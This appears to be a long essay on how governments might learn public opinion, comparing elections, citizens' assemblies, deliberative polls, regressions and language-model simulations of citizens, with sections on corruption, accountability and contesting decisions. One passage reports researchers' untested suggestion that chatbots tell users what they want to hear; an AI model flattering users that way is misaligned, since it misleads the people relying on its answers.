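|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | People in working-class jobs, and women in most countries | Majority views that differ from the status quo, and views that politicians misjudge | Persons: yes, from public biographies. Opinions: partly, by comparing polls with laws, though scholars dispute whose views had the influence |
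| Sortition | People who decline, who are often busy, shy or distrustful | Views that go with low interest in politics or low trust | Persons: yes, if organisers publish the panel's make-up. Opinions: only if members answer the same questions as a good random survey before they start |
| AI proxy models | People without usable data | Unusual combinations of views, opinions outside the answer options, and the views of less educated people when data are thin | Only by asking a random sample of the real people and comparing each answer with the model's, which requires access to the model |

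## Which method best shows what people would think if they were informed?

The regional government may care more about what the retired bus driver would want if he knew the evidence on home nursing than about what he wants today. Nobody can observe informed views across a whole region, because most residents will never study the question. Each method therefore estimates them, based on a different idea of what it takes to be informed.

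| Method | Where the estimate comes from | What counts as informed | What must hold for the estimate to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | A representative's own judgement | Committee hearings, staff briefings and debate | Constituents who knew what he knows would weigh it as he does |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample's answers after discussion | A few days of briefings, experts and small groups | Other people would have changed their minds as the sample did |
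| Regression | The views of people who already know a lot | Full marks on a short test | Learning would make badly informed people think like well-informed people of the same background |
| Language-model simulation | Simulated citizens' answers after reading and discussion | Whatever the modeller puts in the instructions | The model starts from people's real views and changes them as people do |

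A trustee's judgement is the hardest of these to test, because he doesn't claim to be estimating anyone's opinion. He may also value things differently from his constituents. A lawyer and a bus driver can read the same survival figures and still disagree about how much tax the benefit is worth. Representatives may not be good at guessing informed opinion, since politicians in five countries misjudged what voters already thought. A direct test would compare a representative's votes with the conclusions of a random sample of his constituents who had studied the same bills, and without one the case for the trustee rests on argument.

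### A weekend in Dallas

Organisers of a deliberative poll survey a group of people, inform them about an issue, and survey them again to find out what they think once informed. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. People with opposing views check the briefing material, and between the two surveys participants talk in moderated groups and question competing experts. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't write joint recommendations. They answer the surveys in confidence, so nobody has to go along with the group. In *Dissensus on Consensus* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Fishkin writes that participants' opinions don't consistently become less varied.

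*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large American case, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the country met in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions but received no briefing and held no discussions.

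Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table gives party averages for five proposals that sharply divided Democrats and Republicans.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
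| Keep DACA, which protects people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 |

Colorado Politics (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home fell from 79 to 40 percent. The control group hardly changed. Democrats shifted by similar amounts on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. But the parties ended no closer than they began on the Green New Deal and on oil and gas. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, find that the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of 26 sharply divisive proposals.

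When the researchers surveyed both groups again ten months later, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change no longer stood out against the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a good answer if the region wants advice this month, but a weaker one if the weekend is supposed to reveal what people really think. Participants who changed back may have forgotten the evidence or given up a view they held only because of an unusual weekend, and the surveys don't show which.

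Participants' voting intentions, by contrast, differed from the control group's a year later. In October 2020 the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, while participants favoured him by 28.2. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing, and had learned more about who controlled Congress. The difference was concentrated among people with centrist to slightly left-leaning views, especially those without degrees.

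A gap this large calls for some caution. In Bartels's simulations, fully informing voters never changed the winner of a presidential election. Either regressions miss most of the effect of learning on votes, or the weekend changed something besides knowledge, such as people's interest in politics or their feelings about the other party.

### Is a weekend long enough?

Anyone who prefers Althaus's regression can object that a weekend doesn't make a person informed. The Dallas timetable supports this. If each of the five subjects had one small-group session and one session with experts, at 90 minutes each, participants would have spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. In a group of 13, each person would have had about seven minutes to speak per session. Someone who has followed health policy for twenty years knows things that people can't learn in a weekend, and a regression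 can draw on the views of such people.

But the regression also uses a low standard for being informed. In Ahlstrom-Vij's Brexit model, voters count as fully informed if they answer four questions correctly, even if they have never heard an argument. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received information but didn't discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. If that is generally true, facts alone don't explain why well-informed people think differently from badly informed people of the same background. The difference may come from years of reading and arguing, or from whatever made some of them interested in politics, in which case teaching the others wouldn't remove it.

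Opinion nevertheless shifts in roughly the same direction under both methods. Althaus's regression estimated that informed Americans would be less conservative on most social questions but more conservative on the limits of government and, according to Ahlstrom-Vij, both more dovish and more interventionist abroad. On average, the Dallas participants moved left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and right on the economy. The results are only loosely comparable because the questions and years differ, and the shifts differ in size. Still, a regression and a weekend of discussion have different faults, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

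### Six language models and two reactors

A language model could in principle simulate the weekend with much less effort. Jang, Min and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, tested whether it can in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). They used six models, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to small, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

They first tested how well the models predicted opinions before any discussion. Each model played 640 Koreans and chose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys. The profiles gave each person's age, sex, education, region and a short life story. On average, the models missed the survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, 98 percent of GPT-6 Sol's personas preferred looser income limits on housing loans to special provisions for newlyweds and parents, compared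 with 53 percent in the survey. GPT-6 Sol's average error was 41 points with no profile, 30 with the four demographic facts and 31 with the life story as well, so adding the life stories did not reduce the error.

The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. Where one group of Koreans favoured a position more than another, GPT-6 Sol's personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. None of the six models got the direction right in a majority of comparisons. A simulated assembly built this way would have the right mix of ages and regions but would start deliberating with the wrong opinions.

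Jang and colleagues then put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Over three rounds, each one read the discussion so far and spoke once. Each also gave its position in a private survey before the debate and after every round. Between 35 and 50 percent changed sides. Two other language models judged the exchanges respectful and found that speakers responded to each other more as the debate went on.

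Persuasion seems to explain little of this movement. The researchers tested for it with a control they call a sealed monologue, in which they ran the same rooms again but let each agent see only its own earlier speeches. If the agents had been persuading each other, most of the movement should have disappeared, leaving the rooms near three against three. Instead, the rooms ended in almost the same place as in the debates. On which climate technology to support first, GPT-6 Sol's debates finished with an average of 1.50 agents out of six for renewable energy, and its monologues with 1.45. For five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room.

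The other agents had some effect. On how to solve environmental problems, the question that split GPT-6 Sol's personas most evenly, debates ended with an average of 2.50 agents for tougher penalties and monologues with 1.95. But a room's final split depended mostly on the model. On six of seven questions, rooms ended with similar splits whether all six agents, three or none had started on a given side. When the researchers added one line reminding each agent which side it supported, the share of GPT-6 Sol's agents that switched sides fell from about half to almost none.

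The judges couldn't have detected any of this from the transcripts. They scored the monologues at least as high as the debates for reasoning, concern for the common good and respect. An official who reads a thoughtful simulated debate about home nursing therefore learns what arguments exist, but not whether residents would find them convincing.

The hardest test used a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 AI agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

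| | At the start | After the information | After the debate | After a sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

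After the debate, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, while about 59 percent of the real panel still supported resuming it. The models missed the final result by 10 to 29 percentage points. A forecast that kept the panel's first answers unchanged would have missed it by about two points. That approach isn't safe in general, since it would have been off by 39 points for Dallas Republicans on undocumented immigrants.

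The panel also changed more than these percentages suggest, because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8 percent of the panel at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39. About a third of the panel made up their minds, but the balance between the sides hardly changed.

The agents' responses to an argument also depended on its stated source. Jang and colleagues showed each agent the same argument against its position under different labels. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own last speech, 93 percent of GPT-6 Sol's agents switched sides, compared with 75 percent when it had no label and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant. All six models were less likely to follow a fellow participant than an anonymous statement, which is a problem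 for a simulation of people listening to each other.

All six models had learned in training that the real panel recommended resuming construction. To test whether this affected the results, the researchers repeated the experiment with an invented name for the plant. No model's results came more than two points closer to the panel's, and three models' results moved further away. Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took whichever side they were told to take.

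The study was a hard test for the models. Each Shin-Kori agent had only five facts about its respondent, far less information than Park and colleagues got from the two-hour interviews that improved their predictions. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a question before answering. The agents received two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three rounds of short speeches, whereas the real panel had three days with experts, question sessions and moderators. Richer data and a fuller programme might improve the results, but they would have to correct the direction of the opinion change as well as the size of the errors. Reading the summaries moved five of the six models towards halting, while the real panel moved slightly towards resuming after its information stage. The committee that ran the poll hasn't released individual answers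 from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents that changed their minds matched the people who did.

### Chatbots that talk to real people

Language models have done better at informing people who then answer for themselves. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. It recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six models and one of 12 topics. Three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

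Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support after the chats too. This association was statistically significant for both the questions on American policy and those on chatbots, but the researchers found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the chats it was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent in a discussion group would, but they haven't tested this.

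These results support deliberative polls more than they support simulation. A person alone with a chatbot feels no pressure from a group. If people who talk to a chatbot change their views in the same way as people in a discussion group, social pressure is less likely to explain the group's change. Both could still be biased in the same way, for example if the chatbots and the people who write briefing papers rely on similar sources. The experiment doesn't show that a model can predict how a given person's views would change, because the participants were real people. No published test is known in which simulated citizens changed their minds as a real panel did.

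### How could anyone check an idealised view?

Of the four methods, only the deliberative poll records what people say after they have learned more, so it is the best standard available for testing the others. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, suggest calibrating a simulated panel on a past event with a known result, such as a vote by residents on a city budget. They would use simulations to test rules for panels, such as how to recruit members or how long to prepare them, and don't propose to replace real panels.

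The Shin-Kori test was a check of this kind, and it exposed a weakness in the idea, since a model's training data may already include reports of the result. A stricter test would record a prediction for every member before a new panel meets and compare it with that member's final answer. The predictions would also have to beat simple guesses, such as that nobody changes sides or that everyone moves by the average amount seen in earlier polls.

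A model that passed would predict what people think after such a weekend, but the weekend might mislead them. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of 21 deliberative polls, addresses the concern that discussion moves people away from the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and thought. Researchers can count how often members move towards the views of the more advantaged people in their group. They can't easily tell whether this is a distortion, because the advantaged members may have had more influence or may have known more. Settling that would require knowing where unlimited thought would have led, which is what the poll was supposed to estimate. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their benchmark. A chatbot might inform people better than a deliberative poll does, and it would then score badly because its results differed from the poll's.

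Specifying better conditions in advance helps only up to a point. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) want discussion to be, among other things, informed (claims are reasonably accurate), balanced (arguments meet counter-arguments), conscientious (people listen with respect) and substantive (people judge arguments on their merits). Few people would object to these conditions, but they don't determine the programme.

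Suppose one hospital panel spends a day on survival rates and costs, and afterwards 65 percent of its members prefer home nurses. A second panel hears the same facts but spends half the day with patients who were ill at home, and 48 percent prefer nurses. Both panels had accurate information and a civil discussion. An economist may say that the patients' stories distracted the second panel from the evidence, while a patients' group may say that the first panel never learned what home care is like.

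Better-informed people can't settle the matter if they also disagree. After the Dallas weekend, Republicans still rated the proposal on undocumented immigrants at 5.3 and Democrats at 2.4, and people who disagree about policy will often disagree about which experts should be heard. Members of each hospital panel may also prefer the preparation they were given. Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberative polling grew out of Western liberal democracy, and that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share the idea behind it of a desirable way to influence people.

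Researchers can vary the conditions and see how much the answer changes. The economist and the patients' group could each design a programme, and the region could assign volunteers to one or the other at random. Researchers can do the same with a regression by changing which variables they hold constant, and with a language model by changing the evidence and the instructions. If 65 percent of people favour nurses after one programme and 63 percent after the other, the dispute about conditions hardly matters for this decision. If the results are 65 and 48 percent, the region can't report a single informed opinion until someone decides which programme prepared people better.

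## Who answers for a bad decision?

Suppose the region pays for home nurses instead of hospital beds, and two years later it can't recruit enough nurses and patients wait longer. The people who decided may have made an honest mistake, never read the staffing figures, or done a nursing company a favour. The retired bus driver needs somebody to explain the decision, and he is safer if that person stood to lose something by deciding badly.

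### What an official can lose

A simple model shows how the threat of losing office works. A company offers an official a favour worth r to him, such as a well-paid job for his son. V is the value he puts on staying in office, and q is the amount by which accepting the favour raises his chance of losing it. If he cares only about his own gain, he refuses when

r < q × V

If V is 100, he refuses any favour worth less than 50 when q is 0.5, but only favours worth less than 5 when q is 0.05. The evenings he saves by not reading the staffing figures also count as a favour, so the same condition predicts whether he reads them. The model leaves out conscience, and plenty of people turn down bribes they could safely take. It measures how well voters are protected against an official who would take them.

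q is the chance that voters find out about a favour, multiplied by the damage to the politician's chance of re-election if they do. If voters find out about half of all favours and each discovery lowers his chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, q is 0.05. Rational ignorance makes voters less likely to find out. The damage is small in a safe seat, or where voters think the other candidates are just as bad.

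Wanting to stay in office can also make an official easier to influence with money. If a donation raises his chance of re-election by 10 percentage points and voters' disapproval of it lowers that chance by only 5, he gains by accepting it, even if he spends none of the money on himself.

| Who decides | V | q | Favours that the fear of losing office deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected official, closely watched | 100 | 0.5 | Up to 50 |
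| Elected official, hardly watched | 100 | 0.05 | Up to 5 |
| Citizen who serves once by lot | 0 | Any | None |
| AI model | None | None | None, so only its developer or operator can feel a threat |

A citizen who serves once by lot has no office to keep, so q × V is zero no matter how closely people watch him. He also has no campaign to pay for, so a campaign donation is worthless to him.

### Do voters punish what they find out?

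Brazil's government began a programme in 2003 that allows a test of the case for elections. It picked municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days to check how the mayor had spent federal money. It then published the main findings online and gave them to the media. The lottery also determined whether a town was audited before or after the 2004 elections. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, a study of 373 first-term mayors, the economists Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare mayors with the same number of corrupt acts by whether voters had seen the audit report before the election.

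On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, but the effect varied with what the auditors found. Where they reported two corrupt acts, his chance fell by 7 points, from roughly 41 to 34 percent, and where they reported three, it fell by almost 14. The effects were larger in towns with local radio. Two reported corrupt acts lowered a mayor's chance by 11 points in towns with one local station, and a clean report raised it by 17 points in towns with local radio. Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters already expect some corruption and punish a mayor only when he turns out to be more corrupt than they thought.

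These penalties are small next to some of the favours. In São Francisco do Conde, Bahia, auditors found that the town had paid a company 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The company gave the mayor and his family an apartment worth 600,000 reais. If such a mayor were certain to be exposed and expected this to cut his chance of re-election by 14 percentage points, he would have to value another term at about 4.3 million reais for refusing the apartment to be worthwhile. But by July 2005, thirteen audit lotteries had reached only about 13 percent of eligible municipalities. If an audit were the only way to catch him, he would have to value the term at about 33 million.

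Even so, the prospect of another election does seem to restrain mayors, though only partly. In a companion paper, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 percent less than mayors who couldn't. This is the nearest thing to a real test of V = 0, but a mayor barred from standing again isn't much like a citizen picked by lot. He has already won elections, has had years to get to know the local contractors, and may want some other office.

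Contrary to the simple model, the effect of re-election was larger in towns with less access to information, where q ought to be lower. Perhaps journalists and prosecutors in well-informed towns restrain every mayor, including those in their last term, so elections make less difference there. Courts can punish even mayors who don't want another term. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a later paper by Avis, Ferraz and Finan, gives this explanation some support. It found that a past audit cut later corruption by 8 percent and raised the likelihood of legal action by 20 percent.

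### Leaflets that changed nothing

Telling voters more about their politicians doesn't reliably change their votes. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports six coordinated field trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. The researchers committed to publishing the results whatever they were. In the two months before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video about how their politician had performed compared with others. In Benin, for instance, voters learned whether their National Assembly member took part in sessions more or less than other members did.

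Most of the teams had first asked voters what they believed, so they knew whether the news about politicians' records would be better or worse than expected. Voters' beliefs were almost unrelated to the actual records (a correlation of 0.05), so they had a lot to learn. Yet good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 points and bad news raised it by 0.4, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. With 24,007 observations, the trials had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 5 votes in 100. They could have missed a smaller effect, such as 3 votes in 100, which can decide a close race.

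The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because news had little effect on average in both. Ferraz and Finan found large effects only when they separated mild reports from severe ones. Dunning and colleagues found that bigger surprises didn't have bigger effects, so publicity is a more likely explanation for the difference than severity. The trials informed people privately, whereas radio stations broadcast the audit findings to whole towns, which gave the mayor's opponents something to campaign with. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the challenger showed the findings on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. The publicity explanation fits the fire-alarm account of elections. It isn't proven, because radio stations weren't randomly assigned to towns, though Ferraz and Finan's results held up when they allowed for other differences between the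 towns.

Voters who learn more may still not get better government, because politicians adjust to what voters know, and the adjustment can leave voters worse off. Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita showed this with formal models in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014).

Suppose voters can't tell whether their mayor is able, so they judge him by the state of the roads. Hiring a bad contractor in return for a favour would ruin the roads and raise his chance of losing office by 0.5. If office is worth 100 to him, he refuses favours worth less than 50. Then a reliable newspaper tells everyone how able he is. Voters now keep an able mayor even if the roads are poor, so hiring the bad contractor raises his chance of losing by only 0.1, and he accepts any favour worth more than 10. The newspaper helps voters choose able mayors but gives those mayors less reason to refuse favours.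 More information can also help by exposing favours, and only evidence about a particular place can show which effect is larger there.

### Judging the decision or deferring to it

Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, associate elections with accountability and lotteries with deference. Voters judge, if only roughly, what their representatives did and can eventually remove them, which limits how badly things can go. When an assembly drawn by lot has the final say, other citizens may criticise it or march against it, but their judgement never formally counts. Such an assembly lacks the limit that elections provide, though its members have no reason to pander to voters or raise money.

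Landa and Pevnick think this is a bad exchange if the assembly has real power. The influence that gives members a reason to study also gives others a reason to bribe them. The bribe needn't be explicit. If a trade group is known for giving good jobs to former members who helped it, new members have a reason to help it even without an offer. An elected representative has to consider how voters will judge his choices at the next election, while a member chosen by lot knows he will leave whatever he does.

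The assembly's resemblance to the public gives some protection, as Landa and Pevnick accept. If most people would hate a law, most members probably would too. But resemblance doesn't stop members from voting themselves generous pay and pensions, and it does little to prevent favours whose cost is spread thinly across the public. Suppose a contract that suits a nursing company costs each of a million residents 20. The public loses 20 million, but each member loses only 20 and would gain by accepting any larger payment. The company could give 1,000 to each of 51 members, a majority of the 101, for a total of 51,000.

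How much worse this is than an election depends on how well the election works. Landa and Pevnick compare lotteries with well-designed electoral systems, in which voters notice misconduct. In a poorly monitored town, where q is 0.05, an elected mayor resists corruption hardly more than a citizen with V = 0, and he also has campaign debts. Existing assemblies can't settle the comparison, because most only give advice, so a company would gain little by corrupting their members.

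### What can replace the threat of losing office?

In the doctoral thesis *Lottocracy as Democracy*, Jakobi (2023) accepts that citizens couldn't punish members of an assembly chosen by lottery, and argues that they shouldn't. Members have no manifesto, so there is no standard for judging their votes. Their job is to vote as they think right, so punishing them for a vote would mean punishing an honest opinion. They didn't seek office, and publicity could expose them to threats. If the public could overturn a decision it disliked, the choice would return to people who hadn't studied the question.

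These are good reasons for not punishing members for their votes. They don't apply to bribes, and Jakobi agrees that such selfish behaviour has to be prevented.

Ancient Athens, which filled many offices by lot, audited its magistrates when their terms ended. Any citizen could accude them of bribery or misusing funds, and a guilty magistrate might have to repay up to ten times the sum involved. This kind of fine works even when V is zero, because it grows with the bribe. If the fine is ten times the bribe and the culprit can pay, the expected fine is larger than the bribe whenever the chance of conviction is more than one in ten.

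It is hard to prove that a member was rewarded for a decision, because a job offered two years after the assembly closes may have nothing to do with it. The region could bar members from working for companies affected by their decisions, but that would be hard on a hospital porter who served on a hospital panel. Landa and Pevnick add that stiff penalties would put people off serving, and that those who still agreed would be unusual, perhaps bolder or keener on fame. This would make the assembly less like the public in ways that quotas for age and education can't correct.

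If members serve for only a few weekends, a company has little time to befriend them and has to start again with the next group. But Landa and Pevnick point out that inexperienced members depend on civil servants for information. Civil servants who dislike a policy can delay it until the members have gone. Short terms also make it harder to get explanations. By the time the region discovers that it can't recruit nurses, the panel that recommended them will have long since dispersed. The region could call members back after a year or two to answer questions, but it would have no way to make them attend.

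Jakobi's main reply is that accountability also includes explaining decisions. She argues that the assembly should report what it decided, justify it, and apologise if it turns out to be wrong. The members themselves should write the justification, without attaching names to individual views. Suppose the hospital panel wrote that it preferred home nursing because it expected the region to recruit 300 nurses a year. If recruitment fell short over the next two years, critics could point to the mistaken forecast and needn't accuse the panel of caring too little about patients. Members who don't face re-election also have less reason to hide a mistake.

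Having to give reasons may also improve the decision. Jakobi describes a 2022 laboratory experiment by Herne and colleagues in which people divided money between themselves and two other players. Those who had to justify their division to the others divided the money more fairly. This supports requiring members to give each other reasons during the discussions. It is less relevant to an unsigned public report, since no member has to defend his own choice in it.

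Jakobi suggests that a later assembly or an oversight committee could decide whether to accept the explanations and release a bonus, with part of it paid five or ten years after the decision. She presents this as a reward and rejects sanctions. In the sanction model, though, losing an expected bonus has the same effect as losing office. If the bonus is worth 50 and taking a favour raises the chance of losing it by 0.3, the member refuses favours worth less than 15. The committee would also need a standard for judging the explanations, and she objects to punishing members partly because no such standard exists.

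Most citizens' assemblies advise an elected government, which reviews the advice, makes the decision and can lose office over it. Landa and Pevnick prefer this arrangement. They also want the public to treat the advice as useful evidence but not as decisive, because the more people trust an assembly, the more a company gains by corrupting it. If the decision turns out badly, however, the minister can say that he followed the citizens' recommendation, and the citizens can say that they only advised. To prevent this, the minister could state before acting which recommendations he accepts and why, and take responsibility for the result.

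### Who answers for a model's output?

Nobody can bribe, frighten or shame an AI model. A government can quickly replace a faulty model, but the threat of replacement doesn't make the model more careful. Any deterrent has to work on the people who build the model, buy it or act on its output.

*Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) reviews research on AI and political representation. It describes two roles for people involved in decisions made with AI, both taken from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. One is to take responsibility for the decision, so that citizens know whom to hold to account. The other is to explain the decision in terms that those affected can understand and dispute. The same person could do both.

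Either role can become a formality. People who supervise automated systems often approve whatever the system produces, and over time they lose the skill to do the task themselves. An official who has to sign off 200 modelled results in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. He is answerable for decisions he hasn't studied, and his attention is as limited as any citizen's. The explanations can also be empty, because an official who doesn't know how the system reached a result can still invent a plausible reason afterwards, which Crootof and her colleagues call "deceptively justificatory".

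It helps to name a person responsible for each stage of the work in advance, and to keep records that would show where something went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who should answer | What to keep on record |
|---|---|---|
| The data about the driver were wrong or out of date | The authority that collected them | The source and date of each fact |
| "Better informed" had a meaning that few people would accept | The minister or council that approved the definition | The variables held constant, or the exact instructions and evidence given to a language model |
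| A new version of the model gave different answers | The developer, and the official who installed it | Version numbers, and the same test questions run on both versions |
| The rule for adding people up changed the result | Whoever chose the rule | The result under each plausible rule |
| The published decision didn't match the output | The official who published it | The original output, stored where he can't alter it |

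For a regression, these records are nearly enough. An auditor with the data behind the Brexit example could reproduce each model's result and ask whoever chose one of the models to defend that choice.

A language model is harder to audit, because a log records its inputs and outputs but not why it gave an answer. If asked, the model can give reasons, but they may have little to do with how it reached the answer. An auditor can instead rerun the model with small changes, such as reversing the order of the options, which often changed some models' answers in the Brazilian experiment. If the region's answer on home nursing changed that easily, the official who relied on it would struggle to justify doing so.

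The developer can lose money and reputation. If the contract is worth V to the developer, and careless work saves it r but raises its chance of losing the contract by q, the original condition applies. The region can raise q by commissioning audits and keeping a second supplier available. But when something fails, the developer may say that it supplied a general tool and the region wrote the instructions, while the region says that it trusted the developer. Rymon expects elected representatives to take on more of this responsibility, because they would guide how disputed ideas such as fairness are translated into technical settings. Voters could then hold them to account for those settings. But bad roads are far easier to notice than a badly chosen variable, so q would probably be low.

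Idealised views are also hard to check, because the driver's denial doesn't prove the model wrong. The minister can answer any complaint by saying that the driver would agree if he knew more, so public anger no longer counts as evidence of a mistake. The region would be open to blame only if it said in advance what would count as failure, such as waiting times above a certain length after two years.

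Under modelled democracy, even voters' power to dismiss a government would depend on an estimate. A person can get full marks on its knowledge test without having heard about the mayor's apartment. Modelled voters would punish the mayor only as much as well-informed people of the same background already do. If the government appointed the statisticians, it would choose the people whose calculation decides whether it stays in office.

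## How can a citizen challenge the result?

To get more hospital beds, the retired bus driver has to get the decision to fund home nurses changed, not just vote out the people who made it. In an elected system he has several ways to try. He can support an opposition party that promises beds and could repeal the plan if it wins. He can ask a court to strike the plan down if the region broke the law or violated his rights. In some places he and enough other citizens can force a referendum, and almost anywhere he can join a protest. If the nursing service turned him away because its file has the wrong date of birth, he can have the file corrected.

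Some of these routes close if the region uses a different method alone and treats the result as final.

| Route | Elections | Binding assembly drawn by lot | Binding model of idealised views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | Open, because opponents can win seats | Weak, because opponents can argue but can't win seats | Open mainly to opponents who persuade well-informed people |
| Repeal | Open to a new majority | Open if someone calls a new assembly | Open if someone collects new data and runs the model again |
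| Courts | Open | Open, for example if the lottery was unfair | Open for errors in data or procedure, but a judge can't easily test the estimate |
| Referendum | Open where the constitution allows it | Closed, because voters would get the final say back | Closed, because it would count the opinions that the model corrects |
| Protest | Open, because representatives want votes | Weak, because members leave without facing voters | Weak, because a march doesn't change the estimate |
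| Correcting one's record | Open, for example on the electoral roll | Matters little, since the draw uses few facts about him | Open for facts about him, but not for his idealised view |

Actual proposals give citizens some ways to object. Guerrero's chambers would publish draft laws for comment, and modelled democracy would replace only the election, leaving courts and protest in place. But the model would also decide the next election, and Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that parties would then pay less attention to movements based on ignorance.

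### Deferring to an assembly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that a binding assembly requires blind deference from everyone outside it. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she calls deference blind when a person has no reason to expect the decisions to match those he would make himself with the relevant information. A citizen who knows nothing about a technical question can therefore leave it to an official without deferring blindly, if he has reason to think the official shares his aims. Elected representatives give him some reason by standing on a programme. Assembly members have no programme and often change their minds drastically, so he can't tell what they will decide.

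Lafont argues that even if the assembly is probably right, citizens can't share its view without knowing the reasons for it. "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own," she writes. Suppose a majority approves gene editing of human embryos. To share that view, a citizen has to know whether the majority thinks the technique is harmless or thinks its benefits outweigh its risks, because each reason has different consequences for the citizen's other beliefs.

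The political theorist Robert Goodin replied to Cristina Lafont's 2019 book, *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020), published in the Journal of Deliberative Democracy. He points out that passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain because they judge that someone must coordinate the escape and the captain is best placed to do it. He argues that deference isn't blind if people decide for themselves when to defer and to whom, after checking how closely the values and beliefs of those they would defer to match their own.

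Goodin's political example is a deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived opposed to a president chosen by two thirds of parliament. They changed their minds when they considered that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. Goodin thinks a television viewer who learned this could reasonably do the same.

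Goodin is right that deference can be selective. Lafont seems to go too far in seeing no particular reason to expect an assembly to match the public's will better than a commission would. If other bus drivers came to prefer home nurses and said why, the driver would learn something that a commission of economists couldn't tell him. But the Australian viewers still had a vote, and about 55 percent of voters rejected the republic. Goodin also says that his argument doesn't justify demanding deference from anyone who isn't persuaded by it, and he treats citizens' control over their rulers as a separate requirement. His reply therefore supports assemblies that advise voters, but it doesn't help a citizen whom a binding assembly has failed to persuade. Lafont would give that citizen an effective legal right to contest the decision.

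### Ireland's referendums

Irish assemblies only advise, and nobody can change the constitution without a referendum. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. At the time, the constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and a majority also recommended replacing that clause with one that let parliament legislate on abortion. The government put a clause of that kind to voters in May 2018, and 66.4 percent approved it.

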